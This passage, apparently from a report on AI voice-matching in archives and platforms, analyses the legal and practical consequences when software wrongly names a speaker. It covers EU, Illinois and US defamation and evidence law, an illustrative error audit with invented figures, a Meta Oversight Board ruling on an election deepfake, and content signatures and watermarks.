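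In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law may waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate. Police may therefore be exempt even though a wrong match could lead to an arrest, while the exception does not cover archives.

A second reviewer helps more when the two make their mistakes independently. In the earlier example, one reviewer's checks raised the share of right names to 72.5%. A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise it to about 89% if their mistakes were independent. If the same resemblance misled both, the second would add little. The Act requires separate checks but doesn't require either person to listen without knowing the software's answer.

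The rule would also take a large archive many hours to follow. The software in that example produced 18,600 names, so the two reviewers would need 620 hours in total if each spent one minute on each name. That workload may lead archives to publish fewer names, which would do no harm where most of the names are wrong.

The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, along with most other duties for this kind of high-risk system, until December 2, 2027. The regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since July 27, 2026. Lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service has since updated.

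Many archives may not have to comply even after December 2027, because the duties will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when a type and model was first sold, so an archive could buy old software in 2029 and still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include national archives but not private podcast libraries, have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

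The AI Act therefore offers the councillor almost nothing in December 2026. Once its duties apply, she will be able to complain to a regulator, but the Act doesn't create a right to compensation. Her claim to correction under the GDPR doesn't depend on these dates.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

Now suppose the councillor, the archive and the platform are all in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers voiceprints but does not define them. Before a private organization collects people's voiceprints, it must tell them in writing, explain why it is collecting the voiceprints and how long it will keep them, and obtain a written release. The law does not exempt publicly available recordings, but it does exempt state and local government bodies, so the councillor could not use it against a city archive.

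She could claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or her actual losses if they are higher. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that people can sue without showing further harm. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. An archive that negligently enrolled 6,000 people protected by the law could still owe $6 million, even if every name it published was right.

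In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in December 2025, an Illinois woman alleges that the company's meeting transcription assistant created a voiceprint of her without consent, although she had never opened an account. Plaintiffs have made similar allegations against Otter.ai, another transcription company. One issue in such cases is whether software creates a voiceprint if it only separates speakers without identifying them by name. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a case about automated ordering, a federal judge allowed a voiceprint claim to proceed because the plaintiff plausibly alleged that the technology could identify people from their voices.

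These suits concern the collection of voice data, so a wrong name is neither necessary nor sufficient for a claim. The woman who really spoke at the meeting might also have a claim, because the software analyzed her voice to look for a match. If the software had taken the councillor's name from a caption, neither she nor the councillor would have a claim under this law.

Texas also regulates voiceprints collected for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can enforce its law. Since January 2026, the law has made clear that a recording's presence on the internet does not by itself count as consent unless the speaker made it public. An archive that enrolls people from other broadcasters' clips should not assume that those people have consented.

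### Defamation and the problem of fault

To win a defamation case in the United States, the councillor must show that somebody published a false and damaging statement of fact about her and was sufficiently at fault. The first part should be easy to show, because naming her as the speaker is a factual claim, and a report that she advocated arson would damage almost anyone's reputation.

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court considered a claim by the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson that the journalist Janet Malcolm had invented or altered his words. The court held that changing a quotation doesn't by itself prove that a writer knowingly published something false, unless the change materially alters the meaning. It also explained that a false quotation can cause harm by attributing an untrue factual claim to the speaker or by suggesting an unpleasant attitude or character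 that the speaker doesn't have. The case went back for trial, and a jury eventually found in Malcolm's favor.

The second kind of harm closely fits the councillor's case. The archive's transcript records the words accurately but wrongly attributes them to her, which makes her appear to support violence.

Fault is much harder to prove. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official must show by clear and convincing evidence that the publisher acted with "actual malice", meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Recklessness requires that the publisher had serious doubts about the statement, so carelessness is not enough. An ordinary resident whom the software misnamed would usually need to prove only negligence.

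The archive's error rate could become important evidence. If the archive knew that most of its names for street interviews were wrong and still published them as facts, a jury might infer that it had serious doubts about them. An archive that got 97% of its names right, like the one in the earlier table, could more easily say that it believed each name, including the wrong ones.

The actual malice standard discourages archives from testing their software, because a test report could show that they had reason to doubt the names. Avoiding tests does not fully protect an archive, since the Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that deliberately avoiding the truth can show actual malice. But failing to investigate is usually not enough. The GDPR instead encourages testing, because it requires the archive to demonstrate that it took reasonable steps.

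A complaint from the councillor would give the archive reason to doubt the name, but it may come too late to help her. Courts generally judge a publisher's state of mind at the time of publication, and leaving a page online usually doesn't count as publishing it again. The time limit for defamation claims also normally runs from the first publication. In Illinois that limit is one year, while the state's Supreme Court has allowed five years for voiceprint claims. A councillor who finds the label after three years might still be able to sue over the collection of her voiceprint, but not over the accusation.

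Recent lawsuits about AI output have faced similar obstacles. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. Walters also could not show negligence, actual malice or recoverable damages. A warning beside every automatically assigned name might similarly help an archive, but transcript readers have less reason than chatbot users to expect invented facts.

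*Battle v. Microsoft*, filed in 2023, was closer to the councillor's case. Jeffery Battle, a businessman, alleged that Microsoft's Bing search engine had mixed facts about him with facts about Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been convicted of a terrorism offense. A court sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024 without deciding whether Microsoft was liable for confusing the two men.

### When a platform writes the label itself

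Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects online services and their users from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If the archive uploads the clip under the councillor's name, the platform is almost certainly safe from her defamation claim. Courts have applied this protection even when a platform knew about a complaint and left the content online. Her notice to the platform would have more legal force in Europe.

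The answer may change if the platform's own software chose the name. Section 230 doesn't protect a company for information it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing. The archive supplied the sound, but nothing in the clip named the councillor. The platform assembled the gallery, set the threshold and added a new accusation.

A platform could argue that its software only organizes other people's material. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued over a Google search result that placed his name beside words about indecency with a child, which came from a different case listed on the same page. A federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Google because it had only performed automated editorial work on someone else's text.

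But Google had shortened text that already contained both the name and the words. In the councillor's case, the platform's software supplied the name, so the argument against protection is stronger. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), another appeals court held that a website loses protection when it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The archive could lawfully preserve the words here, but the name makes the transcript defamatory. No court seems to have ruled on a speaker label, however, and even if the platform lost Section 230 protection, the councillor would still have to prove actual malice.

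The archive might also argue that it is protected as a user of the vendor's service because the vendor provided the name. That argument is weak if the archive chose whom to enroll and how close a match had to be, because it then helped create the label.

### Proving who spoke in an American court

If the archive maintains that the councillor was the speaker, both sides will need evidence about the voice. Rule 901(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a witness to identify a voice if they have heard it at any time in circumstances that connect it with the alleged speaker. A former colleague of the councillor could do this without scientific training. State courts have their own rules, many of them similar.

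The standard is low because the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably accept the identification, and the jury decides whether the witness is right. This is convenient for ordinary disputes, such as whether a business partner made a call, but it protects little against a good voice clone. Even a witness who knows the councillor's voice well could honestly identify a clone as her.

An expert faces a stricter test. Under Rule 702, the side offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. Morrison and Thompson report that in published rulings from 1967 to 1999, courts admitted voice experts' testimony 22 times and excluded it 15 times, usually in disputes over spectrograms. In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), a federal judge excluded spectrographic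 evidence because its error rates were unknown and varied widely with the conditions. As of 2017, such evidence had not survived a challenge under the federal standard in any later reported case.

The admissibility of automatic speaker comparison was less settled. In 2015, prosecutors in a New York terrorism case, *United States v. Ahmed*, offered testimony based partly on speaker recognition software. The court held a long hearing, but the case ended in a plea agreement before the judge ruled. A forensic expert with a validated system would have a reasonable chance of satisfying Rule 702, but the archive's uncalibrated score of 0.62 would be of little use to that expert.

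A party might try to offer the software's output without an expert, by having a technician authenticate it under Rule 901(b)(9) with evidence that the process is accurate. Proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standards of Rule 702 whenever the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025, with comments due in February 2026. Under the normal timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

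The Justice Department's representative on the advisory committee voted against publishing the proposal. Some critics fear it would encourage lawyers to offer a machine's answer without a witness the other side could question. Supporters reply that this can already happen, and that the rule would at least make a judge examine the method. They have a good point about the archive's label, which looks like an ordinary business record but depends on a statistical comparison. But a judge without an expert to question may struggle to discover that the software was calibrated on the wrong kind of speech.

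The committee also drafted a rule for suspected deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but kept it in reserve instead of publishing it for comment in 2025. Anyone who claimed that AI had fabricated a recording would first have to produce evidence of this. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely genuine than not. This would be a higher standard than the present one, under which it may be enough for someone who knows the speaker's voice to identify it.

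Supporters of a new rule worry that jurors will be unable to ignore a convincing fake once they have heard it. The committee saw less urgency because courts had so far dealt with few disputes about deepfakes and had long handled forgery under the existing rules. A special rule might also encourage parties to challenge genuine recordings. The draft's first step addresses this by requiring more than a bare claim that "it's AI". However, that requirement could disadvantage a defendant who really is the victim of a voice clone but can't afford an expert to find the initial evidence.

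### Gaps in the law

Laws that protect a person's voice mostly concern copying. In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, Kato explains that Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extended the state's protection of name and likeness to voices and also covers tools whose primary purpose is cloning them. He adds that no US federal statute directly addressed unauthorized voice replicas as of July 2024, and that Japanese courts had not tested whether Japan's protection for celebrities covers the voice. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would create a national right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance.

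None of these measures would help the councillor, because the recording is genuine speech by another woman, not a clone of the councillor's voice. If it were a clone, she might have a claim against the forger, but she would still need defamation or data protection law to act against an archive that innocently published it under her name.

Stronger rights against copying could make wrong names more harmful. Kato points out that if software attributes a licensed voice clone to the wrong actor, that actor could sue the company that made the clone and use the match as evidence. A court would then need to know how often the software names the wrong person, which the vendor may never have measured.

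Few laws would make the vendor publish that figure. When the postponed parts of the AI Act apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to state how accurate those systems are in the instructions for use. The archive will receive those instructions, but the Act doesn't require it to pass them on to readers. The GDPR requires reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate but doesn't specify a test or an acceptable error rate. The Illinois law concerns consent. A US court may ask about error rates under Rule 702, but only when someone offers expert evidence.

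The councillor also has to learn that the label exists. Under the GDPR, the archive should normally have told her when it enrolled her voice from somebody else's recording, but archives are exempt if telling people would take disproportionate effort. The woman who really spoke is even less likely to hear from the archive, because it doesn't know who she is.

Since December 2, 2026, EU law has required even older programs that generate speech to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can detect. No equivalent rule expressly requires the archive to tell readers that software chose the councillor's name.

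## What archives and platforms could do

The law leaves many choices about voice matching to the institutions that use it. An archive can spend months deciding who is speaking on a 1975 tape, but it may know little about the tape's history, and the people recorded never agreed to a voice search. A platform can question whoever uploaded a clip, but a false clip may reach most of its audience within a day.

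### Options for an archive

The table lists eight options for the radio archive, which could combine several of them.

| Option | What it mainly reduces | Main cost | Who may object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic naming | Wrong names chosen by software | Speakers stay hard to find | Historians |
| A name only with a second source besides the voice | Names given to lookalikes and clones | Research time for each name | People who study poorly documented groups |
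| No name below a tested standard | Wrong names for strangers | Some right names stay hidden | Users who want a fuller catalogue |
| Names shown as suggestions, with their basis | Readers' overconfidence | Readers may still repeat the name as fact | The people named |
| Tests on the archive's own tapes, with published results | Badly chosen thresholds | Hundreds of hours of checking | Managers and lawyers |
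| A log of who or what assigned each name | Repeated errors that nobody can trace | Extra work for each name | Cataloguers |
| Notice, appeal and corrected copies | Errors that last for years | Staff to handle complaints | Archivists who fear political pressure |
| Limits on who may search by voice | Right names that expose people | Slower research | Journalists and historians |

In its *SAA Core Values Statement and Code of Ethics*, revised in August 2025, the Society of American Archivists asks archivists to provide the widest possible access within legal and ethical limits. It also asks them to protect people's privacy, particularly that of people who had no say in a collection's creation or use. This group includes almost anyone whose voice a reporter recorded in passing. The society acknowledges that its principles can conflict and doesn't rank them.

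The Oral History Association's *Archiving Oral History* (2019) recommends that access to interviews be consistent with the speaker's intentions. It warns that an archive may endanger some speakers, such as undocumented immigrants and people hiding from former abusers. A voice search for the anonymous woman in the 1980 interview would go against both the recommendation and the warning.

The archive should therefore leave anonymous and closed interviews out of the search. Running the software and hiding the results would still create a file that links voices to names, which a court might order the archive to hand over. The association cites the Belfast Project, in which Boston College recorded former paramilitaries who expected confidentiality. US courts later ordered the college to give some interviews to investigators from Northern Ireland.

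An archive that rejects automatic naming will still publish some wrong names, as the BBC did in its human-written summaries. A ban also prevents staff from using the technology for useful work. As a possible compromise, Vallet and colleagues set a high threshold for INA's public demonstration and proposed a lower one for professionals, who would find more recordings of a speaker but would have to check each match by ear.

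Requiring a second source would catch many cases where the software confuses similar voices, provided the source connects the name with the voice. Someone saying "Thank you, Minister" to the speaker does this better than a summary that only mentions the minister. But the rule favors people who are already well documented. A cabinet minister will appear in program logs, while a cleaner who led a strike may not. The archive can partly make up for this by playing unlabeled clips to people from the community and asking who is speaking, without telling them the software's answer. They may also be wrong, but they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the software.

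*AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* (Colavizza and Jaillant, 2026) advises archivists to review AI-drafted descriptions and treat them as "non-authoritative suggestions". Valdosta State University Archives' *AI Assisted Workflows* lists speaker labels among the parts of an AI transcript that need especially careful review. A useful suggestion would include its basis, for example: "Possibly X. Voice match only; about one in eight names with similar scores was wrong in our 2026 test."

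The councillor would reasonably object even to being named as "possibly" the speaker, because someone copying the transcript might leave that word out. For damaging statements, the archive could show suggested names only to staff until they find other evidence of who spoke.

### Auditing 100,000 segments

Suppose the archive has 100,000 segments of speech, and 12,000 of them match someone in the gallery with a score of at least 0.40. Before publishing the names, the archive's staff want to know how many are wrong.

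Staff sort the 12,000 names by score into four groups of 3,000, then use a random number generator to pick 300 from each group. Two people compare the voices without seeing the software's answer and look for other evidence, such as a programme log. At ten minutes per name, each person needs 200 hours to check all 1,200 names. Checking only the best-documented tapes would be quicker but misleading. The table gives invented results.

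| Score | Names checked | Wrong | Share wrong | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.72 or higher | 300 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.2–2.4% |
| 0.61 to 0.72 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 1.6–5.6% |
| 0.50 to 0.61 | 300 | 39 | 13.0% | 9.7–17.3% |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 300 | 130 | 43.3% | 37.8–49.0% |

In total, 180 of the 1,200 names are wrong, or 15%. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* names, the usual 95% margin of error is

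margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin here is about 2 percentage points, so the software has probably misnamed between 1,560 and 2,040 of the 12,000 segments. The ranges in the table come from Wilson's method, which is more reliable than this formula when errors are rare.

To choose a threshold, the archive has to decide how many missing names would be as bad as one wrong name. Suppose it decides on 19. Publishing 100 names from the second group would add 97 right names and three wrong ones. The three wrong names are as bad as 57 missing ones, fewer than the 97 gained, so the group is worth publishing. In the third group, the 13 wrong names are as bad as 247 missing ones, more than the 87 right names gained. In general, if one wrong name is as bad as *c* missing ones, a group is worth publishing when the share of wrong names is below 1/(1 + *c*). For *c* = 19, that limit is 5%.

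The next table applies the audit to all 12,000 names. Each penalty is the number of correct names withheld plus *c* times the number of wrong names published.

| Lowest score published | Wrong names published | Right names withheld | Cost, *c* = 3 | Cost, *c* = 19 | Cost, *c* = 99 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.40 | 1,800 | 0 | 5,400 | 34,200 | 178,200 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 1,700 | 3,200 | 11,200 | 51,200 |
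| 0.61 | 110 | 4,310 | 4,640 | 6,400 | 15,200 |
| 0.72 | 20 | 7,220 | 7,280 | 7,600 | 9,200 |
| No names published | 0 | 10,200 | 10,200 | 10,200 | 10,200 |

With *c* = 19, the best threshold is 0.61, and publishing nothing would be better than using either of the lower thresholds. The table leaves out enrolled people whose segments scored below 0.40. The archive misses them at every threshold, so they don't affect the choice.

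An audit cannot determine *c*, and its value can differ between uses. A value of 3 might suit a private search tool whose users check every result. The archive might choose 19 for gardening advice and 99 or more for a speech advocating arson.

The second group is borderline because its error rate could be as high as 5.6%, which is above the limit. If staff checked another 300 names from that group and found nine more errors, the top of the range would fall to 4.7%, just below the limit.

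The audit could look more precise than it is, because one diarization mistake can affect many segments of a recording. If the 1,200 names came from only 300 recordings, four from each, and errors within a recording usually occurred together (a correlation of 0.8), the margin of error would be about 3.7 points instead of 2. Taking no more than one segment from each recording would avoid most of this problem.

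Staff will also fail to identify some speakers. If they had found 180 wrong names and couldn't decide about another 60, the share of wrong names in the sample would be between 15% and 20%, before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out those 60 would make the software look more accurate than it is, because they probably include the worst recordings. The archive also needs a new audit when it changes the software or greatly enlarges the gallery.

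Colavizza and Jaillant recommend that archives choose their own measures of success, such as the share of AI-drafted descriptions that staff accept with minor edits. That measure would be risky for names because reviewers may accept wrong ones, so the archive should publish the error rate from the audit instead. At a threshold of 0.61, that would be 11 errors in 600 names, or 1.8%. Lawyers may worry that a politician will quote the figure in court, but a low error rate would also help the archive defend itself.

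### Logs, corrections and access

FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), draft guidance from a group of US federal agencies, recommends recording where AI was involved, what it did, and which person or program was responsible. It also recommends that institutions distinguish between verified information, claims by a known source, and information that nobody can verify independently. Archives can do this with PREMIS, an existing standard for preservation records, which has fields for both software and human reviewers. The University of Virginia Library's AI toolkit for archivists includes a decision log.

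The log for the radio interview would contain the software version, the voice samples used for X, the score, the runner-up, the threshold, the reviewers' answers and any other evidence. If staff later discovered that two of X's five samples were actually of a reporter, they could find every attribution that relied on those samples. Without a log, they would have to recheck everything labeled "X".

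The 6,000 segments with names above the threshold might involve only 300 people, so the archive could send each living person one letter with a link to the recordings. It could also publish a list of corrections and put a permanent link in each transcript, so that a historian with an old copy could check whether a name had changed.

Some politicians will appeal to try to get their names removed from embarrassing recordings. Someone other than the person who assigned the name should decide the appeal and record the reasons. The Society of American Archivists says archivists should not alter records to conceal facts, so an archive with good evidence of who spoke should keep the name even if the speaker objects.

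Access to the search tool needs separate rules. If anyone could upload a voice sample, a violent man could use an old voicemail from his ex-wife to look for her in a collection of interviews. The archive could let the public search for officeholders from a fixed list, and require researchers searching for anyone else to explain their purpose and work under supervision. Journalists may reasonably object that officials could use this approval process to block an investigation, so the archive should publish its criteria and allow appeals here too. It should also restrict access to the search records, since the society asks archivists to keep users' research confidential.

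An archive that sends tapes to an outside service could also require in its contract that the service not make the contents of interviews available for machine learning. Douglas Boyd, who directs an oral history center at the University of Kentucky, designed his SpeakEZ system as a closed one with this restriction, and he explains why in the Oral History Association's *Author Interview* (2026).

### The election recording in Iraqi Kurdistan

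Less than two weeks before Iraqi Kurdistan's parliamentary election in October 2024, a media outlet affiliated with the Kurdistan Democratic Party published a two-minute recording on Facebook. The caption named the speakers as Bafel and Qubad Talabani, brothers from the region's other main party, and said they were discussing plans to rig the vote. The outlet had about four million followers, and the post drew about 200,000 views.

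According to the Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, two users reported the Facebook post as misinformation, and Meta closed both reports without human review. A system that looks for posts likely to spread had also flagged the post, but Meta decided it was not spreading fast enough to need review. When one user appealed, Meta relied on a classifier's score and left the post unlabeled.

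Meta meanwhile found three other posts of the same recording, with more than 1.5 million views in total. It consulted a news organization and one of the outside groups that advise it on harmful content. They pointed to stilted conversation, disjointed background sound and results from AI detectors. Meta then labeled some posts as possibly "digitally created or altered", but not the one the user had appealed.

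The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions and can overturn them, ruled in June 2025 that this post needed the label too. Meta had argued that labeling every copy might also label posts that debunked the recording. The Board found no evidence that this would confuse people and thought labeling only some copies was more likely to mislead them. It preferred a label to removal because a label restricts speech less. It also criticized Meta because the company could automatically detect and label AI-made still images but not audio or video, and because it did not offer the label in Sorani Kurdish, the caption's language.

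In *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025), Meta accepted the ruling on the post. For future cases, it said it would label identical copies it finds, except those shared to condemn or debunk the recording. It also said its labels were available in more than 70 languages, but did not say whether Sorani Kurdish was one of them.

The exception for debunking is sensible if the caption makes clear that the recording is fake. The Board had asked for labels on "identical or similar" content, but Meta promised them only for identical content, so someone who trimmed the recording or added music might avoid the label. The ruling also came eight months after the election. The Board may have less influence than before, too. The National (2025) reports that critics think Meta weakened the Board by phasing out independent fact-checkers.

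The label marked the audio as possibly fake, which was reasonable given the evidence, but it did not cover the possibility that the recording was a genuine conversation between two other men. A platform could cover both possibilities by adding "Speakers not confirmed" beside the names.

### Disputed names on platforms

YouTube's likeness detection tool searches for AI imitations of people who sign up for it. YouTube opened the tool to some officials, journalists and candidates in March 2026. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that it mainly looks for faces. If it finds a match, the person can review the video and ask for its removal. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* says removal is not guaranteed, because the company protects parody and content in the public interest.

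TechYes' *Youtube likeness detection ai deepfake expansion all adults* reports that YouTube has since decided to open the tool to all adults, who enroll by scanning their faces. YouTube has called the number of removal requests "very small". This could mean that harmful imitations are rare, that the tool misses them, or that people tolerate most of what it finds.

The tool would find no face in a video that plays a cloned voice over a still photograph of a building. According to Android Authority, a technology news site, people can also request the removal of AI content that imitates their voice, but they may have to find it themselves.

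YouTube could offer a similar search for voices, and sending the results only to the enrolled person would make mistakes much less harmful. Suppose a platform receives a million clips of speech a day, 10,000 people enroll their voices, and the false match rate is one in a million. The software would produce about 10,000 false matches a day. If the platform sent these as private alerts, enrolled people would each receive about one irrelevant clip a day on average, whereas public labels would attach 10,000 wrong names to clips. Private alerts also fit Kato's conclusion in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* that such software can support detection but not "autonomous enforcement".

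For a mistake like the one about the councillor, a platform needs a complaint form with an option such as "This is a real recording, but I am not the speaker."

When it receives such a complaint, the platform could keep the recording online but replace her name with "Speaker disputed" while it asks the uploader for evidence. Clips that are spreading quickly or concern an election should come first, but the Kurdish post shows the danger of relying on popularity alone. If the platform concludes that the name is wrong, it should correct the copies it can find and notify people who shared them.

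A dishonest politician could use the same form to dispute a real recording. Jérôme Cahuzac would presumably have disputed the one in which he discussed his Swiss account, even though he was the speaker. But the label "Speaker disputed" would have been true at the time, and viewers could still have heard the recording. The platform could restore the name when better evidence appeared and limit repeated complaints. The main cost would be hiring reviewers who understand the language and local politics. Meta had no Kurdish-language fact-checkers for the region during the election.

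### Signed recordings and watermarks

A digital signature can show whether anyone has changed a recording since it was signed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main technical standard for this. A recorder or editing program creates a list of claims, such as the time of recording and the edits made, and adds a hash, a short code computed from the file. It then signs the list with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the sound, the hash no longer matches the file.

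A valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed a set of claims about a file, not that the claims are true or that the voice belongs to the named person. If someone played a cloned version of the person's voice through a loudspeaker, a signing recorder would produce a validly signed recording of it.

FADGI lists other ways for signatures to fail. Most commonly, a social media site removes the information when it converts the file, which leaves a genuine recording without its history. Someone with a stolen key can also sign a misleading file, which will pass the check until the key's certificate is revoked.

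An audio watermark is a pattern that listeners can't hear but a detector can find. A company that makes voice clones can add one to everything its program produces. Finding the watermark is good evidence that the program made or altered the sound, but its absence proves little, because a forger may have used a program without watermarks or damaged the pattern by compressing or rerecording the speech. A watermark usually survives file conversion better than information attached to the file, but it carries less detail.

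Neither method can authenticate a tape from 1975. The archive can sign a digital copy today, which would help show that nobody altered the copy afterwards, but the signature would not show what happened to the tape in its first 50 years. FADGI notes that some institutions may not need outside signatures and can expand their existing records instead. If the archive uses AI to rebuild missing sound on a worn tape, it should disclose this, because FADGI counts it as modifying the content. The restored version might also carry a watermark that makes the whole recording look synthetic.

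Archives can collect a better history of newer recordings at the time of deposit. Bedoya Huerta (2026) describes a toolkit that gives archives questions to ask depositors about provenance, and licensing terms that either prohibit AI use or allow limited use with disclosure, review and approval. The Signal's *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Library of Congress blog post, raises the question of how archivists can be sure that nobody has inserted or deleted synthetic words in an interview. Archives could start by asking the depositor for the original file and the names of everyone who edited it.

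The grace period for older programs ended on December 2, 2026, according to Usercentrics, a compliance company, so the EU's duty to mark synthetic speech now covers them too. People who publish deepfakes must also disclose them, but FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, notes that the rules don't require labels on content published before August 2, 2026.

A voluntary code suggests how to comply. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code's main methods are signed, time-stamped information and a watermark that people don't notice. Signatories must also offer a way to check for marks (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). They can add a spoken disclosure to the visible label, which would be useful when people listen without looking at a screen.

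California's AI disclosure rules took effect on August 2, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that they cover companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made audio, offer users a visible or audible one, and provide a free detection tool. Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, the tool only has to recognize content from the company's own system. Someone checking an anonymous clip might have to try several companies' tools, and the clip might come from a program that none of them covers.

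From January 1, 2027, large platforms in California will have to look for information about a file's origin. The National Law Review reports that the law also covers makers of recording devices, with some duties starting in 2028. These rules should make more recordings traceable over time, but they don't require anyone to verify the name of a speaker.

### The case against too much caution

In the audit, the threshold of 0.61 prevents about 1,690 wrong names but also hides 4,310 right ones. Some of the hidden names may belong to a minister who promised in 1982 that a dam would never flood a village. If nobody can find the promise, the villagers lose evidence and the minister avoids embarrassment. The Society of American Archivists wants leaders to answer to "the judgment of history", but historians will have difficulty judging leaders whose statements they can't find.

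Strict rules could also discourage the institutions most likely to follow them. If a public archive can't fund 400 hours of checking, it may publish no names, while an anonymous website runs free software on the same broadcasts and names everyone. Readers would then have only the less careful version. This is a prediction, and there seems to be no good evidence of how often it happens. This risk is also a weak reason for an archive to publish unchecked names, because readers and courts are more likely to believe an archive than an anonymous website.

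A cautious archive can still publish useful names if it starts where they are most useful and easiest to check. These could be the names of officeholders speaking in public, in recordings where a presenter introduces them or an official record lists the speakers. A small archive could audit 300 of these names in about 50 hours per reviewer. If the reviewers found no errors, the share of wrong names would probably be below about 1%. The archive could then publish the names from these recordings and leave tapes without such identification for later.
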